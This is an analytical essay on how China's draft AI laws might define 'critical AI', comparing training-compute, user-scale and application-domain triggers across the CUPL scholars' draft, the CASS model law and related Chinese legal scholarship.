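# Should China's AI law define "critical AI" by compute, user scale or application domain?

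## China's unfinished AI law and the choice of a trigger

China has no single law on artificial intelligence. It regulates AI through general statutes on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, and through administrative rules that each cover one technology, such as recommendation algorithms, deepfakes or chatbots. Since 2023 the government has promised to add a comprehensive AI law, and legal scholars have drafted possible versions.

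The best-known drafts of China's AI law would put heavier duties on some AI systems than on others, but China has not yet defined which ones. A hospital's diagnostic tool could warrant stricter treatment because of where it is used, a chatbot with two hundred million users because of its scale, and a very large unreleased model because of the computation used to build it. The legal test that picks out the strict cases is called the trigger. In March 2024, scholars from seven institutions, led by Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law (CUPL), named their strict category "critical AI" (关键人工智能), but Article 50 of their draft lists several tests side by side and leaves the numbers blank.

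### On the agenda since 2023

On 6 June 2023 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its legislative plan for the year. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Announced State Council Legislative Work Plan 2023*, the plan included preparing a draft AI law for the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPC), the permanent body that passes most Chinese statutes. Feng (2023), in *China to draw up AI regulation in 2023*, reported that people expected a draft, followed by a Standing Committee review and a vote.

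That did not happen. In May 2024 the State Council listed the law again, still as a preparatory project. Two months later Wang Hongyu, who ran the research office of the Standing Committee's Legislative Affairs Commission, gave a speech that Geopolitechs (2024), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, summarised at length. Wang argued that AI's early risks were real but easy to exaggerate, and that failing to develop would be the greatest insecurity. Wang wanted legislators to first extend existing rules to cover new problems, then let local governments or the State Council legislate for particular uses, and pass short laws quickly where the need was urgent. Geopolitechs concluded that China would not enact a general AI law for at least two or three years, and so far it has not.

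The official wording has since become looser. The 2023 and 2024 legislative plans listed a draft "Artificial Intelligence Law" by name. On 11 May 2026 the State Council and the NPC Standing Committee published their 2026 plans, and Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026) quoted the AI passages. The State Council promised to speed up "comprehensive legislation" for the healthy development of AI. The Standing Committee told the responsible bodies to proceed with research and drafting, and said it would schedule a review as circumstances allowed, which in Chinese legislative practice means that the law is on the agenda but has no date.

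According to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026), the State Council's plan also promised faster work on the shared ingredients of AI (data, computing power and algorithms) and on the regulation of major application scenarios. The Chinese text is about safeguarding these ingredients, which sounds more like securing their supply than sorting models by size, so the mention of computing power should not be read as a hint at a compute threshold.

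Officials have repeatedly promised to move faster on the law. On 31 July a spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, said it would speed up the law's progress. On 3 November another NDRC official, Wang Ruomeng, said at a press conference that China would accelerate "foundational, comprehensive" AI legislation, alongside rules for the shared ingredients and for key application scenarios. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported the remarks and noted that China still had no dedicated national AI law. Three days later the Standing Committee closed a session at which it adopted laws on cross-border corruption, public-interest litigation and Antarctic activities. The only AI item in Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) of that session is the ratification of an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization. As of early December 2026 the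 government has not published a draft.

On 7 September the Supreme People's Court issued 24 articles of guidance on AI disputes. The courts could not wait for the AI law, since judges may not refuse a case merely because no statute covers it, as Cheng (2026) explained in *小螺号｜最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性*. The guidance ties liability to how far a company could have controlled the harm. This helps to decide who pays afterwards, but not which systems should face extra checks beforehand, which a trigger would determine.

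For now, the debate over triggers is taking place in scholars' drafts. The two main ones are the CUPL-led draft and the Model Artificial Intelligence Law, led by Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS). DigiChina's *Translation* (2023) labelled the first version of the Model Law an "unofficial scholars' draft", and Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* notes that neither text has legal force. Scholars at Zhejiang University added another draft in October 2026. In Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026), academics said that it responds to companies' complaints about duplicated compliance work, too many procedures before launch, and the burden on small firms.

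### Compute, users, domain

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model, written as a power of ten and abbreviated FLOP. It is a total, like the distance a car has covered, and not a speed. For most language models a rule of thumb gives a fair estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of words in its training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 operations. The developer chooses both figures, so it can tell before training starts whether the model will cross a given threshold. If the test were user scale or application domain, the developer of a general-purpose model, which people can use in many different ways, couldn't tell that early. This is probably the best argument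 for a compute threshold, which legislators in the EU and the US have already tried.

The developer also holds the information about how much compute went into training. Whoever rents out the chips can see part of it, but a regulator sees almost nothing unless somebody reports it. Compute is also an input that tends to rise with capability, but the link weakens as training methods improve, because a later model can match an earlier one with far fewer operations. A fixed threshold therefore becomes outdated, and someone has to keep updating it.

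User scale is the number of people or businesses that use a system, and the count depends on how the law defines a user. A service may have many more registered accounts than active users, and if the law does not specify which to count, companies will be tempted to report the smaller figure. It is also unclear whether a bank that builds a model into its app should count as one user or whether all its customers should count. User scale can be measured only after release, and the provider's own logs are the best record of it, although outsiders can make rough estimates for popular apps.

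Open models make users even harder to count. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the file of parameters that anyone can download and run, it can no longer track most of the model's users. It cannot tell whether a copy is running on a student's laptop or at a hospital's front desk. TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* reports a 31 July statement in which the NDRC's spokesman put worldwide downloads of Chinese models at more than 10 billion. That is more than the number of people alive, so downloads cannot serve as a count of users.

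Application domain is the sector or purpose for which a system is used, such as power grids, medicine or credit. A purpose-built product's domain is clear at the design stage, but a general model's domain becomes clear only at deployment. At that point the hospital or bank using the model knows the domain, often better than the company that trained it. China already has regulators for these sectors, including the National Medical Products Administration, which is among those that oversee AI in healthcare, and the National Financial Regulatory Administration, which covers finance.

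A current example is the revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, which legislators began to review in August 2026. The draft has a separate chapter on autonomous vehicles, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) of 25 August. It requires a self-driving car to pass a test of whether it follows traffic rules, and to be registered, before it may use the road, according to *十四届全国人大常委会第二十四次会议审议多部法律草案和报告* (Zhang and Peng, 2026). These requirements do not depend on how much computation went into the car's software or how many people own one.

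Several of the people closest to the process seem to lean this way. In an interview republished in Li (2026), *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法 专家建议*, Zhi Zhenfeng, a researcher at the CASS Institute of Law, said that AI's uses differ so much between industries that sector rules can be more precise, while a general law that tries to cover everything risks being reduced to empty principles. Zhi would pass the sector rules first and the unified law once conditions are ripe. Wang Hongyu similarly argued in 2024 that a general law should stick to common problems because risks need to be classified differently in different scenarios. Neither was proposing a definition of critical AI, and their comments should not be taken as support for one. But if sector rules handle the sectors, the general law is left with whatever no sector covers. The obvious candidate is the large general-purpose model, for which application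 domain is the weakest of the three tests.

### Two ways to miss

Any trigger is a proxy for serious harm, which is what legislators care about. Compute, user scale and application domain are each over-inclusive, because they apply the strict rules to some systems that pose little danger, and under-inclusive, because they miss some dangerous ones.

| Trigger | Over-inclusion: a harmless system inside | Under-inclusion: a risky system outside |
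|---|---|---|
| Training compute | A huge model that only forecasts the weather | A small model that decides who gets a loan |
| User scale | A photo filter with 100 million users | A grid controller with a dozen operators |
| Application domain | A hospital's appointment scheduler | A general model, tied to no sector, that helps someone write malware |

Moving a threshold trades one error for the other, and so does combining tests. If a system is critical when it meets any one test, the law misses fewer dangerous systems but covers more harmless ones. Requiring a system to meet every test has the opposite effect. Drafters therefore have to decide which error is worse, and that choice is as much political as technical. Companies lose money and time when the law covers too much, and they complain early and by name, whereas most of the people who would be harmed when it covers too little do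 not know this until something has gone wrong.

Chinese officials have been fairly open that they worry more about regulating AI too heavily than too lightly. In a speech, Wang Hongyu cited Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865, which required a person to walk ahead of every self-propelled vehicle, as an example of how a law can hold back an industry. The phrase "healthy development" in the 2026 plans suggests the same concern. A broad trigger would therefore be hard to get adopted, whatever its merits.

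### Who applies the test, and what follows

Either companies or the authorities can apply the trigger to actual systems. Under self-assessment, a developer adds up its training compute and notifies the regulator if the total exceeds the limit. Under designation, the authorities might inform a power company that its control network counts as critical information infrastructure, the Chinese category for networks and systems vital to sectors such as energy, transport and finance.

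Self-assessment is quick and cheap, and it suits tests that depend on a number only the company has. It also gives a company near the line a reason to undercount, for instance by leaving out the operations used in a later round of training. Designation by a regulator suits tests that call for judgement, such as whether hospital software really affects treatment. But a regulator cannot designate a system it doesn't know about, which is a serious problem for models that stay inside a laboratory. User scale falls between the two, since the provider has the exact figure but a regulator can usually tell when the reported one is absurd.

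The duties that follow matter just as much. A permit requires a company to wait for approval, so a self-driving car stays off the road until it has passed its test. Filing (备案) means that a company registers its service with the authorities, as when a chatbot provider submits details of its algorithm. The CASS model law would reserve permits for activities on a published negative list. In practice, filing can be close to a permit. Chinese providers covered by the filing rules must file before launch and, in some cases, undergo a security assessment too, according to Legal 500. In April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main AI regulator, began a national campaign whose targets included services that had not filed. The similarity between filing and permits helps explain the complaints that the Zhejiang draft responds to.

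Covering too many AI systems does more harm when the duty is stricter. A broad trigger may be tolerable if it only requires a form, but intolerable if it leads to a year's wait.

### The trigger China already has

China already uses a fourth trigger for generative AI services, based on whether a service can shape what people think or bring them together to act. The Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023, took this test from the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms. They require a service offered to the public to go through filing and, where applicable, a security assessment if it has what Legal 500 translates as "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities".

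That test suits the concern behind it, which is speech, but it fits other harms badly. Software that balances the load on a power grid does not influence anyone's opinions, yet its failure could black out a city. The measures also exclude research and development that the public cannot access, so they do not cover a model that a company uses only in-house, however capable it is. Seven departments issued the measures as departmental rules, which rank below statute. A lawyer interviewed in *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (Zhong, 2026) said that courts can use them to judge what care a company owed, but not as the direct basis for deciding a copyright claim.

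Even so, the test may well survive in a future law. Zhi Zhenfeng wants legislators to move algorithm filing and security assessment from departmental rules into higher-ranking law when the time is right. Regulators have also begun to add other tests. Under ethics review measures that took effect in March 2026, outside experts may have to review models with a significant impact on public opinion, as well as highly autonomous AI in safety-critical settings. The second category depends on the setting and how far the system acts on its own.

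## The scholars' draft: what counts as critical AI and who disputes the test

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, the CUPL-led draft, wrote 96 articles in all, and Article 50 makes four kinds of AI critical:

- AI applied to critical information infrastructure
- AI with a significant impact on personal rights and interests, such as life, freedom and dignity
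- foundation models that have reached "a certain level" of compute, parameters and scale of use
- other cases that laws or administrative regulations prescribe

A system needs to fit only one of these descriptions, so the drafters accepted some over-inclusion from the start.

### Reading Article 50

The State Council's *关键信息基础设施安全保护条例* (2021), the regulations on protecting critical information infrastructure, cover important systems in listed sectors. They also cover important systems elsewhere if their failure or a data leak could seriously harm national security, people's livelihoods or the public interest. For AI in this infrastructure, Article 50 of the scholars' draft requires only that it be "applied" there, whatever it does. Software that balances the load on a designated grid network is therefore critical, and on a literal reading so is the network's spam filter.

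The item on life, freedom and dignity depends on an AI system's effects rather than its sector. Diagnostic software and self-driving cars would presumably qualify. Credit scoring is less certain, because being refused a loan is mainly an economic loss, and Zhang Linghan described this item using the term 人身权益 (rights of the person), which Chinese law distinguishes from property rights (Yang, Zhang and colleagues 2024, *人工智能法*, a symposium in Beihang University's journal). A large bank's lending model might still be critical because it runs inside designated infrastructure, while a small lender's model would not be.

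The drafters did not explain how large an impact must be to count as "significant". Article 35 uses the same idea. It lets people whose interests an AI product may significantly affect demand an explanation, reject a fully automated decision and have it redone with human involvement. These rights do not depend on whether the AI is classed as critical, so a rejected borrower might have them either way.

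Only the foundation-model item mentions size, and it has no numbers. Article 94, which defines the draft's terms, covers neither "critical AI" nor "foundation model". "Compute" could mean the total operations used in training, but elsewhere in the draft it refers to computing infrastructure, such as the national resources the state is to allocate under Article 10. A limit on the size of a company's computing cluster would be a very different rule from a limit on a training run. Parameters also need a counting rule, because many recent models use only some of them for each token. A model with 1 trillion parameters that uses 50 billion per token is twenty times larger if all its parameters are counted than if only those in use are.

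It is also unclear whether a model must be large on all three measures. The English translation joins them with "and", which suggests that it must. A huge model that nobody outside the laboratory uses would then not be critical, whereas a small but very popular model would be if one measure is enough. But the "and" is weak evidence, because Chinese lists often use only punctuation and translators add the word. In the symposium, Zhang Linghan replaced all three measures with "a certain capability level", which suggests that they are indicators of capability rather than separate conditions.

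The last item allows additions, but only through laws or through administrative regulations, which the State Council issues. A single ministry could not add a category of critical AI through its own departmental rules. It could probably help decide what "a certain level" means, because the draft leaves the grading standards to the departments in charge. Changing the threshold would therefore be easier than adding a category.

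### From grading to registration

The authorities, not the companies, decide which systems are critical. Under Article 61, the state grades AI by its importance to economic and social development and by the harm it could do to national security, the public interest, or the rights of individuals and organisations. The departments in charge of AI write the standards and adjust them as technology, industries and applications change. The State Council's regulations on network data security (*网络数据安全管理条例*) use almost the same formula to grade data.

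Under Article 62, the state identifies critical AI and announces the results. A provider that receives notice has seven working days to register on a national AI supervision platform. The department then has 30 working days to record the filing or ask for more material. This is a filing requirement, and nothing in Articles 50 to 57 requires a permit.

The procedure works better for a hospital's software than for a large model. No article requires developers to report how much compute they used or how many parameters their models have. Developers must assess risks before release, but Article 42 only requires them to keep the report for at least three years, not submit it. Article 65 lets officials question a company and inspect its records, but they must first know which company to investigate. The duty to register also falls on providers, not developers, so it would not reveal unreleased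 models.

### The precedent in critical infrastructure

China already has a similar designation scheme for critical information infrastructure. *《关键信息基础设施安全保护条例》速读* (Duan, Cai and Wang, 2021), written for the law firm Han Kun, explains that under the 2021 regulations each sector's regulator writes the identification rules, designates systems and notifies their operators. Operators do not decide their own status. If a system changes substantially, the operator reports the change and the regulator decides again within three months. The scholars' draft sets no such deadline for critical AI and has no procedure for taking a system off the list.

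Under the Ministry of Transport's *铁路关键信息基础设施安全保护管理办法* (2023), for example, the National Railway Administration writes the rules for identifying critical information infrastructure in the railway sector, files them with the Ministry of Public Security and sends a copy to the Cyberspace Administration. A railway regulator knows which systems keep trains running, but no ministry has comparable expertise in foundation models. Article 59 of the scholars' draft nonetheless leaves each department in charge of AI within its own area.

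Cheng Ying, a drafter from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, raised this problem in the symposium. Cheng cited a British white paper's argument that general-purpose models are too broad for any one regulator's remit, and recommended that the law leave room for new coordinating arrangements. Article 58 provides for a national coordination mechanism, whose work includes advancing standards on grading and the security of critical AI. The mechanism would be a sensible way to set the missing thresholds.

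The two schemes also differ on secrecy. The 2021 regulations do not require regulators to publish their designations, probably to protect confidentiality, according to Duan, Cai and Wang. Article 62 would have the state announce which AI is critical. Announcing that a control program is critical because of where it runs would reveal that the network is designated, which is useful to an attacker. The drafters would need to exempt such programs from the announcement or leave the reason off the list.

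The precedent also suggests that if legislators passed Article 50 as it stands, AI developers could wait years for the blanks to be filled. After China adopted its Cybersecurity Law, companies waited five years to learn how the authorities would designate critical infrastructure, as DigiChina's *After 5 Years, China’s Cybersecurity Rules for Critical Infrastructure Come Into Focus* (2021) recounts. The railway rules came more than two years after that.

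### What the label changes

Critical AI carries these duties on top of the ordinary ones:

| Matter | Ordinary AI | Critical AI |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Before release and after significant changes; records kept for three years | Also at least once a year, with a report to the authorities |
| Registration | Only where other rules require it | Within seven working days of notice |
| Organisation | No special body | A security management body and a named person responsible |
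| Risks and incidents | Prompt handling; report major incidents | Also an emergency plan, a risk disclosure system and a means of human supervision |
| Corporate changes | No special report | Report mergers, divisions and dissolution |
| Liability for harm | Provider pays if it breached its duties under the law | Provider pays unless it proves that it was not at fault |

Critical AI developers must also write rules for data labelling and audit the work. They and providers must plan, build and use security measures at the same time as the system. Much of this is probably routine for a large company, but a ten-person medical start-up would need the same security body, because Articles 51 to 57 do not exempt small firms. In the symposium, Cheng Ying argued that identical duties can give big companies an advantage, and proposed simpler filing and fewer registration items for smaller ones.

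The biggest difference is in liability, where Article 85 puts the burden of proof on the provider of critical AI. That burden may decide the case if, for example, a diagnostic tool misses a tumour, because the patient rarely has the logs or test results that would show what went wrong.

But the draft does not settle when a system becomes critical under the liability rule. The registration deadline runs from the authorities' notice, while the liability rule does not mention a notice. If meeting Article 50 is enough, a patient could ask a court to treat an undesignated tool as critical. If a notice is required, the burden shifts only after the authorities issue it, so a slow regulator would leave patients worse off.

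Critical AI faces the same fines as ordinary AI, which in serious cases can reach 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5 per cent of the previous year's turnover under Article 82. Article 93 lets the authorities reduce or waive administrative and criminal penalties for companies that have effective compliance systems and accept responsibility, but it does not cover compensation to victims.

Article 77 requires developers of general-purpose models, whether or not the models are critical, to use value alignment, meaning methods that make a model act in line with human values, and to report regular safety assessments to the authorities. Article 94 defines general-purpose AI as having broad cognitive capabilities and uses in multiple fields, with no size threshold, so many ordinary chatbots would seem to qualify. For them, the lack of numerical thresholds in Article 50 matters more for liability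 and registration than for safety testing.

### The exclusion for open models

Article 95 excludes free and open-source AI from the law, along with scientific research and personal or family use. The open-source exclusion could remove much of what the foundation-model item is meant to cover, because Chinese developers release many of their largest models for free download.

Han Xuzhi of East China University of Political Science and Law, another drafter, defended the exclusion in the symposium. Han argued that publishers of open models cannot effectively control how others use them, and that extra duties would damage the open-source ecosystem. Han proposed excluding the act of providing a free and open model, but Article 95 excludes the AI itself, which might include a hospital's own copy. Article 90 supports the narrower reading. It makes those who build on a foundation model liable for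 the harm they cause and exempts providers of open-source models from joint liability, which would hardly be necessary if the law never applied to them.

Han's research exclusion is also narrow. The law covers development if the product reaches third parties or the public, and only pure research is exempt. A powerful model that a company uses only internally doesn't clearly fit either category.

A blanket exclusion for open models has become harder to defend since 2024. On 15 September 2025, TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found that the framework reflects growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and loss of control over AI. The framework also introduced principles for grading risks, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published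 AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. It is a roadmap and not a law, but whoever writes the grading standards under Article 61 could start from those principles.

### How the drafters describe their own test

Zhang Linghan's phrase "capability level" may only be shorthand. But if capability is the test, a regulator could measure it by giving models standard tasks, and use compute only to decide which models to examine. User numbers would have no role, because having more users does not make a model more capable.

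Cheng Ying wanted the law to weigh application scenario, technical capability and user scale together. Cheng used the terms "high-risk AI" and "foundation models", not "critical AI", so this was a view on how to define the law's strict categories rather than a comment on Article 50. A very capable model with few users and a harmless purpose would be critical on Zhang's description, but Cheng's approach might leave it out and might include a mediocre chatbot with 200 million users. Weighing the factors together is fairer to unusual cases, but it makes the outcome hard for a company to predict.

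Zhang and Cheng both wanted strict rules to apply only to a limited category of AI. Zhang argued that this would reduce the burden on ordinary developers, and Cheng argued that uniform regulation could slow an industry that is still catching up. Neither proposed compute as the deciding measure.

The drafters may have left the numbers blank on purpose. Cheng recommended a law that is "coarse rather than fine" (宜粗不宜细), with details left to sector legislation, and Zheng Zhifeng, another drafter, expected such a law. *中国需要一部怎样的《人工智能法》?* (Zhang Linghan, 2024) calls for a law in the style of general provisions, which legislators would improve step by step. None of the three linked this approach to the blank in Article 50, but it leaves gaps of this kind.

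### The wider argument over scenarios

Other Chinese scholars have argued over how to regulate AI without discussing Article 50, so their views apply to it only indirectly. Xu Wei and Zhang Limei of Chongqing University of Posts and Telecommunications want regulators to grade risk by scenario. Their factors in *人工智能立法* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) are how many people an application reaches, how mature the technology is, how likely accidents are, how far the harm would spread, and which rights it would damage and how badly. User scale is one factor among several. They also called for safety standards that tighten as models become more capable, but did not include compute.

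Their main example is the self-driving car, which they would treat as high-risk at first and move to low-risk as the technology and the roads improve. The adjustable standards in Article 61 might allow this. It is less clear that a standard could remove critical status from a system that Article 50 itself makes critical, and self-driving cars will always affect people's lives. Xu and Zhang also complained that China's existing rules on algorithms call for grading without supplying adequate standards, which makes grading a formality, and the same could happen under Article 61.

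In the interview that Li republished, Zhi Zhenfeng, who wants sector laws first, said that before passing a unified law, legislators should understand how AI develops, how industries use it and how existing rules work in practice. Court cases and local experiments could supply some of that evidence. Dai Xin of Peking University, interviewed alongside Zhi, thought the law should concentrate on a framework, including who decides which matters and by what procedure. Articles 58 to 62 of the scholars' draft provide more of that framework than its definition of critical AI does.

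Sun Xiaoxia of Zhejiang University raises a different objection to sorting AI by domain alone. In *中國人工智能立法* (Sun, 2026), an essay in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, Sun separated what a system can do (能) from its capacity for judgement (智), and both from the task it is given (事). In Sun's view, the danger lies in a mismatch between them. A highly autonomous model that cannot explain its results may do little damage in a game but a great deal in medical diagnosis, while a limited tool that can explain them may be acceptable even in a hospital. The draft's item on life, freedom and dignity could treat the diagnostic model and the hospital tool alike. Sun would classify systems by the maturity of their technical and cognitive abilities as well as by domain and scenario.

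This is a good argument against a pure domain test, but Sun's alternative is difficult to apply. Sun acknowledged that deciding when a system has reached real judgement is among the hardest questions in the field, and suggested looking at reasoning, explanation, transfer to new areas and self-correction. A regulator cannot measure any of these by counting training operations, so the essay does not support a compute threshold either.

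Cheng, Xu and Zhang, and Sun would all give regulators more room to judge each case, which makes it harder for a company to predict which rules will apply to its product. Zhou Hui, who leads the CASS model law, warned in the same symposium that unclear risk tiers disrupt companies' planning and raise their compliance costs. Zhou was talking about risk tiers in general, but the objection fully applies to a threshold of "a certain level".

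## The CASS model law: a permit list and a user threshold

Under the CASS model law, the state would publish a list of AI activities that need a permit. The law has no category called critical AI, and it leaves the criteria for the list largely open. For activities not on the list, the number of users would determine whether a provider has to file, which is a lighter duty than getting a permit.

The drafters published version 1.0 in August 2023, version 2.0 in April 2024 and version 3.0 in June 2025. According to MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024), the group behind version 2.0 came from 20 academies and universities and one company, and included government advisers on AI legislation.

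It is hard to say how much influence that gives them. Wang, Zhu and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China*, cite the Personal Information Protection Law as a case where experts shaped a Chinese statute. But in DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China’s Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023), Graham Webster writes that scholars finished a draft of that law in 2005 at a government office's request, the project stalled for years, and little of their text is visible in the law that took effect in 2021.

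### Three tracks

Zhou Hui explained the design of version 2.0 of the model law in the symposium by Yang and colleagues. Anyone who wants to research or provide AI on the list needs a permit first. A provider of unlisted AI must file once it reaches "a certain user scale", and the authorities supervise it afterwards. Researching unlisted AI, or providing it below that threshold, requires neither a permit nor a filing.

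| Activity | On the list | Not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development only | Permit | Neither |
| Provision, few users | Permit | Neither |
| Provision, users above the threshold | Permit | Filing |

The user threshold was new. Version 1.0 (DigiChina, *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)*, 2023) required every provider outside the permit list to file within 10 working days of starting its service. The filing had to include the area of application, the types of algorithm and a safety self-assessment, but not user numbers or training compute.

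Universal filing would have created a lot of paperwork. The Cyberspace Administration's existing registry covers only certain kinds of algorithm, yet it already had 2,579 entries by August 2024, according to figures Wang and colleagues cite. A threshold exempts small companies from filing and leaves officials with fewer forms to read.

### Who writes the list, and from what

Under Version 1.0, a National AI Office would lead the drafting of the list and update it "periodically", with no fixed interval. The office must consider how important the AI is to economic and social development. It must also consider how badly national security, the public interest, people's rights or the economic order would suffer if someone attacked, tampered with or destroyed the AI, or illegally obtained or used it.

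This second factor resembles a rule for protecting databases. AI can also do harm without being attacked or misused, as when a diagnostic tool misses tumours because its developer trained it on poor data. Read literally, the second factor would not cover that danger, although officials could still list the tool because of its importance. Neither factor mentions compute, parameters or users.

In the DigiChina forum, Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, which arranged the translation, called version 1.0 "hazy" about how officials would develop the list. Whether the law struck the right balance between innovation and safety would depend on what they put on it.

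In *人工智能负面清单管理模式的功能定位和实现路径*, Zhang Xinyu (2025) of the Beijing Institute of Technology proposes starting the list with uses that people generally agree carry major risks, such as those in cybersecurity, chemistry, biology and nuclear facilities, and gradually adding items based on good industry practice. Each item should specify whether it covers a product, a service or a whole system. Officials should review the list regularly and when events require it, and remove an item once its risk is under control.

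This is mostly an application-domain test, so it would miss a general chatbot that could help someone make a pathogen. To cover such a chatbot, officials would need an item based on what a model can do, or on training compute as a stand-in for that. Version 1.0 doesn't rule out either, since items on a negative list can use compute, users, domain or a mixture of them.

### What a permit involves

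Under version 1.0, an applicant must be a legal entity established in China and led by a Chinese citizen. It needs specialists in quality, safety, human supervision and compliance, along with suitable premises and funding. The National AI Office makes a first check within 10 working days. It then has 45 days from accepting the application to decide, and can extend that period by 10.

Each permit has a fixed term and scope. The holder must apply again if a technical improvement, a new use or a different group of users changes the risk. A medical device maker that updates its product once a year may find this tolerable, but a language-model developer that releases a new version every few weeks could spend much of its time waiting for new permits, unless officials ignored small changes in risk.

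Developers on the list must also keep technical documentation, run a quality management system and assess safety during development. Providers have similar duties and must ensure that a person can intervene or take over at any time. Operating without a permit can cost a company up to 4 per cent of its previous year's revenue.

The permit applies to research as well as release, so it could cover a powerful model that a company never offers to anyone. The scholars' draft requires only providers to register critical AI. But a laboratory can seek a permit before training only if it can already tell whether the list includes its model. For a general-purpose model, planned training compute is the only one of the three tests that the laboratory can check that early.

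### Foundation models and later changes

Version 1.0 regulates foundation models separately from the list. Article 43 requires their developers to manage security risks, write rules for companies that build on the model, and stop serving those that seriously break the law. Developers must also publish a yearly social responsibility report and set up an independent body, made up mainly of outsiders, to supervise development. Because the article has no size threshold and the draft does not define "foundation model", a university team training a small model might need the same kind of supervisory body as a large technology company.

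By version 2.0, the drafters were also proposing to ease some developers' duties and liability. Zhou Hui wrote that foundation-model research needed special rules, but suggested reducing developers' duties to protect personal information during that research. Companies that provide free and open-source AI could have their liability reduced or waived under certain conditions. This exemption is narrower than the exclusion in the scholars' draft, because the law would still apply to open models.

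Wang and colleagues list other additions in version 2.0, including an expert ethics committee, specific duties for state bodies and platform operators, and tax benefits for companies that invest in safety. *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2025) keeps the negative-list system of permits and registration. It adds whistleblower protection, more support for small firms, and a safe harbour that protects generative AI from liability under set conditions. Successive versions have mostly eased the burden on companies but kept the permit list.

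### Is a list more predictable?

Zhou Hui presents the list as a way to avoid the uncertainty and compliance costs of unclear risk tiers, especially because AI changes quickly. A company can check whether its product is on the published list. Zhang Xinyu argues that two levels, listed and unlisted, are easier to run than the EU's four risk tiers, and that companies unsure of their tier tend to over-comply by following the strictest standard.

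A list offers this certainty only once it is published. Version 1.0 requires the authorities to publish it at least six months before the law takes effect, and lets anyone with doubts about listed activities ask for an explanation. These safeguards are useful but weaker for later changes. The authorities must publish revisions promptly, but the draft sets no notice period and gives existing providers no time to apply for a permit. If officials added companion chatbots to the list, a company already running one could be breaking the law the same day.

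Companies also have to guess what officials will list next. A developer starting a two-year project cares more about what will be on the list in two years than what is on it today, and the factors for revising it are at least as vague as the risk tiers that Zhou criticises. The scholars' draft is better in this respect, because a maker of surgical robots can tell from Article 50 that its product is likely to count as critical before any official has considered it.

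Zhou's objection to unclear criteria also applies to the model law's own "certain user scale", which, like Article 50, gives no number. This gap is easier to fill than the one in the permit list, because officials need only choose a figure and say how to count users. For the list, they still have to decide what makes an activity dangerous enough to need a permit.

Wang and colleagues describe the model law as centralised and precautionary, and the scholars' draft as more flexible because companies can develop AI first and take on extra duties after designation. All five authors' names also appear among the 30 creators of version 3.0, so this does not look like criticism from a rival group. But Wang and colleagues overstate the difference when they contrast the scholars' draft with pre-approval "for all AI technologies", because the model law requires approval only for listed activities. A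 list of five narrow items could burden fewer companies than Article 50, which covers any AI applied to critical information infrastructure, but a list of fifty broad items would burden more.

### What user numbers measure

User scale is a reasonable measure of exposure. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice once in every million conversations, the number of people it misleads grows with the number who use it. A provider that runs its own service can easily count accounts, and better training methods do not make a user threshold obsolete, as they can a compute threshold. A start-up also avoids the cost of filing until it has an audience, when it can probably afford to file.

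But exposure is only one part of risk. A rough estimate also needs the chance that each user causes or suffers harm, and the size of that harm:

expected harm = users × chance of an incident per user × people harmed per incident

A user threshold can miss the more dangerous system, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose an app has 10 million users, each with a one-in-a-million chance of suffering a serious injury in a year. The expected harm is 10 injuries. If a laboratory tool has 50 users, each with a one-in-10,000 chance of causing an accident that injures 100,000 people, the expected harm is 500 injuries.

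The people an AI system puts at risk may not be its users. Version 1.0 defines users as individuals or organisations that make use of AI, so people whose loan applications a bank screens with a model might not count, and pedestrians struck by a self-driving car would not. For such systems, the number of people affected would be a better measure than the number of users, although it is harder to establish.

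A user threshold could also miss suppliers. Version 1.0 treats companies that provide technical support for AI services as providers, but such a company may have only a dozen business customers, each with millions of users. China's current rules on deepfakes avoid this problem. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a survey for the law firm Han Kun (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026), explains that they require both technical supporters and service providers to file if they can influence public opinion or mobilise people. The model law could instead count users across all the services built on one model, but the supplier would then depend on its customers' figures.

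A user threshold also gives companies a reason to split their products. A developer could offer the same model through four apps, each just below the limit, unless the law required adding up their users.

Small services can cause problems too. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm's monthly bulletin, reports that the first phase of the Cyberspace Administration's 2026 campaign dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules. Few of these products could have had a mass audience, so a high user threshold would probably have left most of them outside the filing system. Regulators could still have acted against them, but would first have had to identify them.

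The most serious weakness of the user threshold is timing, because a model crosses it only after people have started to rely on it, and a model that stays in the laboratory never does. If version 2.0 kept the deadlines in version 1.0, a provider would have 10 working days to file and the authority another 30 to record the filing, so a popular app could operate for eight weeks after crossing the threshold before its filing was recorded. Existing rules require services that can influence public opinion to file before launch, so replacing that duty with a user threshold would loosen control over new chatbots.

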